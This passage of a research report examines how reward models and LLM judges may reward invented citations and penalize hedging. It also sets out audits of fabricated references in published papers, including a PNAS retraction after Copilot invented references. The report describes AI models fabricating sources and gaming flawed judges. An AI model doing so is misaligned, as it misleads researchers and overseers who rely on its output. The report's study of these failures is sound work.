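P(A chosen) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

This gives a rough idea of what a reward model could learn from the SciArena votes. If two answers were otherwise equal but one had citations that were more varied by one standard deviation, the experts' 1.8 points would give that answer a 51.8% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.07. Llama's 7.5 points would give it a 57.5% chance, which corresponds to 0.30. A developer who replaced the experts with Llama to save money could therefore teach the reward model to value variety about four times as much as the experts' votes would.

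Even a small bonus could affect training, because when several attempts at a question are otherwise equally good, training encourages the one that gets the bonus. Hou and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, but a reward model can learn to rely on a feature that correlates with graders' choices even if it doesn't cause them.

The votes are riskier to use for a different task. SciArena's answers cited real papers that the models had just received, so a citation was a reasonable sign of quality. A model answering from memory can invent a reference, and a reward model that can't look papers up might score a well-formed fake as highly as a real citation. Similarly, if the judges that supply the votes penalize expressions of doubt, training would discourage models from expressing it. The 2024 study of hedging found that adding doubt to a stronger model's answers made LLM judges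 switch to a weaker model's answers in over 30% of cases.

Experiments have shown that false citations and hedges can change LLM judges' verdicts, and the training experiments described earlier showed that rewards can make a model abstain more or less often. We can still only infer that the reward models companies use have these biases, or that such biases made current models fabricate references or avoid admitting ignorance. The experiments on hedging used general-purpose models as judges, not reward models trained on votes, which may not share the same faults. For example, Skywork was the only one of the four judges in the SciArena analysis that did not favour longer answers, and it strongly disfavoured extra citations.

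One small experiment tested what happens to a model that learns from flawed but highly rated answers. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on up to 50 answers, either clean ones or ones with an added flaw such as a needless authority or excessive length. They then had two judges score its replies to 92 new questions:

| Training answers | Score from GPT-4o | Score from JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
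| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 flawed answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |

GPT-4o preferred the model trained on clean answers, while JudgeLM, a model trained for grading, slightly preferred the one trained on flawed answers. A developer who relied on JudgeLM might have kept the wrong model. But the training taught the model to imitate answers, without a reward, and the researchers did not count the false references it then produced.

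Votes may not be the main cause of fabricated references, since Naboulsi found that most of the increase came before any reward for preferred answers. Graders may still have influenced that earlier stage if developers used their scores to choose the example answers. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, with only one copy's reward depending on whether its references exist, and then compare how many references each copy fabricates.

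## Fabricated references in published work

Most of the fabrication rates so far measure model output before anyone checks it. Audits of published papers count the false references that remain after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove them. Three large audits from 2026 reported 739 invalid references, 4,046 fabricated ones, and an estimated 146,932 in a single year.

### How the three audits counted

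Topaz and colleagues' *Fabricated citations*, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, audited 2,471,758 open-access papers added to PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives the details. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million carried a PubMed number. Software looked up each number and compared the record with the reference. Unless a mismatch had an innocent explanation, such as a shortened title, the software then searched for the reference in four indexes. A reference missing from all four counted as fabricated, and one that matched a real paper but had the wrong number counted as an error.

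The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the weeks up to 18 February 2026. Review articles had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles, but they also have longer reference lists, so any single reference in a review may be no more likely to be fabricated.

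Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences held from 2020 to 2025. They confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 of the papers (1.07%). Of these references, 603 could not be traced at all, and 136 pointed to real papers but had serious errors, such as a wrong title.

Many of these errors have nothing to do with language models. The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% every year from 2020 to 2024, although ChatGPT was released in late 2022. One wrong title, for a paper on a method called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers, probably because a website's "cite" button supplied it. In 2025 the share rose to 1.61%, or about 235 papers, roughly 105 more than there would have been at the earlier average of 0.89%.

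*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a study by a team from Cornell, Berkeley and other universities, used such older errors as a baseline. The team collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Software searched for each title, set aside non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles and searched again. The share of references without a match was fairly stable until late 2022. The team attributed the later rise to language models, without deciding which individual references were false. If, for example, 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.3% had none in 2025, the team would estimate that language models fabricated 0.3% of references in 2025.

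By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly covers social science and law. Projecting the trend to the end of the year gave 146,932 false references for 2025.

### Small error rates and 97 million references

In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz described false alarms as the hardest technical problem of the *Lancet* audit. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that exactly 4,000 of the 97.1 million references are fabricated and that the checker catches all of them, but also flags a few real ones:

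| Real references wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 971,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97,100 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,710 | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 971 | 80% |
| 1 in 250,000 | 388 | 91% |

A checker that is right about 99.9% of real references would raise 97,000 false alarms, far more than the 4,000 fabrications. The 91% precision of Topaz and colleagues' system implies that it wrongly flagged only about one real reference in 250,000. Even so, about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged are probably real.

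The precision figure is based on a check of 500 records. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

Of the flags raised by Xu and colleagues' software, 71% were false alarms, which amounted to about one reference in 1,200. At that rate, 97.1 million references would produce about 79,000 false alarms. The sixteen people who spent a month on 2,530 flags would need more than two and a half years to check that many.

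### Why the totals differ

| Audit | References covered | Total | Basis of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million, from eight conferences, 2020–2025 | 739 | people checked every flag |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million with a PubMed number, 2023 to early 2026 | 4,046 | software count, with a sample checked |
| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | 111 million, from four archives, 2020 to August 2025 | 146,932 for 2025 alone | rise above a baseline, projected to the full year |

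Differences in field and year explain only part of the gap between the audits. Two of them included PubMed Central, and their figures for it still differ enormously. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates 8,140 false references in that archive for August 2025, apparently scaled up from a 10% sample of its papers. That is twice as many in one month as Topaz and colleagues found in three years. With about 51 references per paper, an excess of 0.27% comes to nearly 1,400 false references per 10,000 papers, while Topaz and colleagues counted 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

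The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues left out the 28.5 million references without a PubMed number, and a paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article pointed out that few journals ask authors for these numbers, so publishers or the archive probably add most of them with matching software. A fabricated reference would then usually get no number and be left out of the audit. If all the excess in PubMed Central were among references without a number, only about 1.2% of those would have to be false, which is quite plausible.

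The larger estimate could also be too high, because it assumes that other causes of unmatched references stayed constant after 2022. But recent papers cite more works that indexes have not yet picked up, and a model that rewords a real title produces a reference that looks fabricated. The team's sensitivity tests gave similar results, and they consider their figure a lower bound. The estimate is less certain than the *Lancet* count, but that count is so restricted that it is probably far below the true number.

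A fourth analysis also suggests that the *Lancet* rate is too low. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened just over 4,000 publications from 2025. The journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the suspicious references were real, and the remaining 13 cases were unclear.

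Sixty-five in 4,000 is 1.6%, about seven times the *Lancet* audit's rate for 2025. If 1.6% of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from that year had an invalid reference, the total would be more than 110,000. This estimate is rough because the sample came from five large publishers and nobody checked the less suspicious papers.

### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Most affected papers contain only a few false references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% had one or two. Some had many more, such as a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, but *LLM hallucinations in the wild* offers little evidence that a few very bad papers cause most of the problem. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with some unmatched references, but no more than 10%, rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.02 points.

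False references were more common in computer science and the social sciences, and in arXiv papers whose abstracts read as if a model had helped write them. Across arXiv's subfields, estimated use of language models correlated moderately (0.44) with the rate of false references. This fits the view that models are the main cause, though fields also differ in other ways, such as how many newcomers they attract.

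Newcomers seem to be more at risk. Papers with false references had last authors with fewer earlier publications than the last authors on comparable papers: 27% fewer in PubMed Central, 62% fewer on arXiv and 73% fewer on SSRN. Small teams also had higher rates of false references than large ones. Someone who knows a field well is more likely to notice that a paper by a colleague doesn't exist, and a larger team has more people who might notice.

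Many names in the false references match no known researcher. Those that do match tend to belong to prominent people, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers credited in comparable real references. They are also somewhat more likely to be men. We would expect this if models build references from names that appear often in their training text.

The real references in these papers also favour prominent researchers. The team suggests that models recommended many of these references. If so, the false references are only the detectable part of a larger shift in who gets cited. But inexperienced authors may tend to cite famous researchers even without a model, and the comparison matched papers by field, date and length of reference list, not by the authors' experience.

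### How false references get past authors and reviewers

A language model can fabricate references even when an author only asks it to format them. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain. Its authors had the PubMed numbers of the papers they wanted to cite, and used Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references, a job that ordinary reference software does by looking up each number. They did not check the result. *谁的锅？* (李想俣 and 梅宝, 2026), a Chinese news report on the case, says that most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The commentary also broke the journal's rules by including an AI-generated figure.

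Checking references can fail too. 林 reports that Topaz used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and checked every reference, knowing that models invent them. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned one. It was a false reference that the chatbot had added and Topaz had missed. This near miss led to the *Lancet* audit. An early check does not cover what a chatbot adds later, so the safest time to check is after the last edit.

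Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about their habits, through social media and emails to 300 authors and programme committee members. They received 97 replies and excluded three that contradicted themselves:

| Answer | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Copy reference entries without checking them | 41.5% | all 94 |
| Cite papers suggested by AI without reading them | 17.3% | 75 users of AI tools |
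| Meet false references "often" or "very often" | 41.3% | 75 users of AI tools |
| Do not check references thoroughly when reviewing | 76.7% | 30 reviewers |
| Have never suspected a false reference when reviewing | 80.0% | 30 reviewers |
| Strongly support automatic checks at submission | 70.2% | all 94 |

The most interesting answers came from the reviewers, but there were only 30 of them. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of reviewers who don't check thoroughly could be from about 59% to 88%. People who care about the problem may also have been more likely to reply, and respondents tend to overstate how careful they are. The paper also states that participants who used AI inserted invalid references at significantly higher rates, but a survey of habits can't establish that, because nobody examined the participants' manuscripts.

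Still, the answers suggest why so many fabricated references are published. Although 91.5% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for references, many authors copy entries without checking them, and most reviewers don't look closely.

### Causes that an audit cannot separate

None of the audits can show which model produced a false reference, whether search was on, or whether a model was involved at all, because a published reference carries no record of how it was made. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one non-existent reference to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, which can make a non-existent work look real to people who search for it.

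In both PubMed Central audits, the steep rise in fabricated references begins in mid-2024. CIDRAP reports that Topaz and colleagues attribute this timing to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. But with that delay alone, the first papers written with ChatGPT would have appeared by mid-2023. Researchers may also have taken time to adopt the tools. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests another reason, the arrival of AI search and research assistants that collect references automatically. If so, some false references came from tools that could search, even though systems that cite only what they have retrieved rarely invent a title.

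Paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts or places on author lists, are another possible source of fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues found the same two core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Nobody knows how many fabricated references come from paper mills. They may be hard to count separately from those produced by language models, because mills can use language models too.

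The audits also miss every false reference that someone removed in time, including Topaz's. There are no figures for how many authors delete, but there is some indirect evidence of what editors catch. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work. By contrast, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that 85.3% of the false references in bioRxiv preprints were still there when journals published the papers, but this figure covers only papers that journals accepted. The two findings could both be true if journals mostly stop false references by rejecting whole manuscripts, and seldom correct the reference lists of those they accept.

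Published papers also lag behind current models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated Walters and Wilder's 2023 experiment with recent models, which rarely fabricated references, though some still did. The latest papers in these audits date from February 2026, so the audits can't show whether better models have begun to reduce the rate of fabricated references in published work. The audits also don't count invented findings, which may appear alongside real references.

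### What arXiv and publishers are doing

arXiv's moderators already stop some of these papers without auditing reference lists. By August 2025, false references made up an estimated 2.2% of references in manuscripts they rejected, more than four times the rate in those they accepted. Because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of false references still got through. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv has since introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors. The moderation figures are probably too old to show any effect.

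Publishers' rules for submissions vary, according to the spokespeople and editors whom Naddaf and Quill interviewed:

| Publisher or venue | Response to a false reference in a submission |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | withdraws the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | may reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected |
| Wiley | may ask the author to clarify minor issues |
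| *Review of International Political Economy* | rejects it and bars the authors from resubmitting the work |
| ICLR 2026, an AI conference | rejects it |

Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of false references. At ICLR, software flagged 9,000 of more than 700,000 references for human review, and about 1,000 manuscripts contained at least one flagged reference. The organisers did not disclose how many they rejected. The publisher Frontiers flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, but some turn out to be harmless.

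Other journals check references but have not published results. IOP Publishing now uses Grounded AI's tool on submissions to all its proprietary journals. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* told the news site STAT that they have tools for verifying references. The *Science* journals also use automated checks, and a spokesperson said they had found no false references in their published papers. PLOS was still exploring its options in May 2026.

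There is less agreement about papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of *JAMA* journals, argue that any paper with a fabricated reference should be retracted, partly because that would make authors more careful. Topaz would retract a paper only if the false references are central to its conclusions, and would otherwise publish a correction. Bauchner and Rivara's rule would require retracting all 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit, but only 246 have three or more fabricated references. The number of fabricated references is only a rough guide to how much they matter, though, because a paper's main argument can depend on a single one.

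A correction seems reasonable when the intended source exists. In January 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* contained a garbled reference to one of his preprints, and by March the journal had corrected it. The authors said the error came from a language model's suggestion and did not affect their conclusions.

When Topaz and colleagues completed their audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). They had acted on about 45. Publishers may still act on others, since many were only a few months old and *PNAS* took nine months to retract its commentary. But other papers already cite some of the fabricated references, and a later retraction won't remove them from those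 papers' reference lists.
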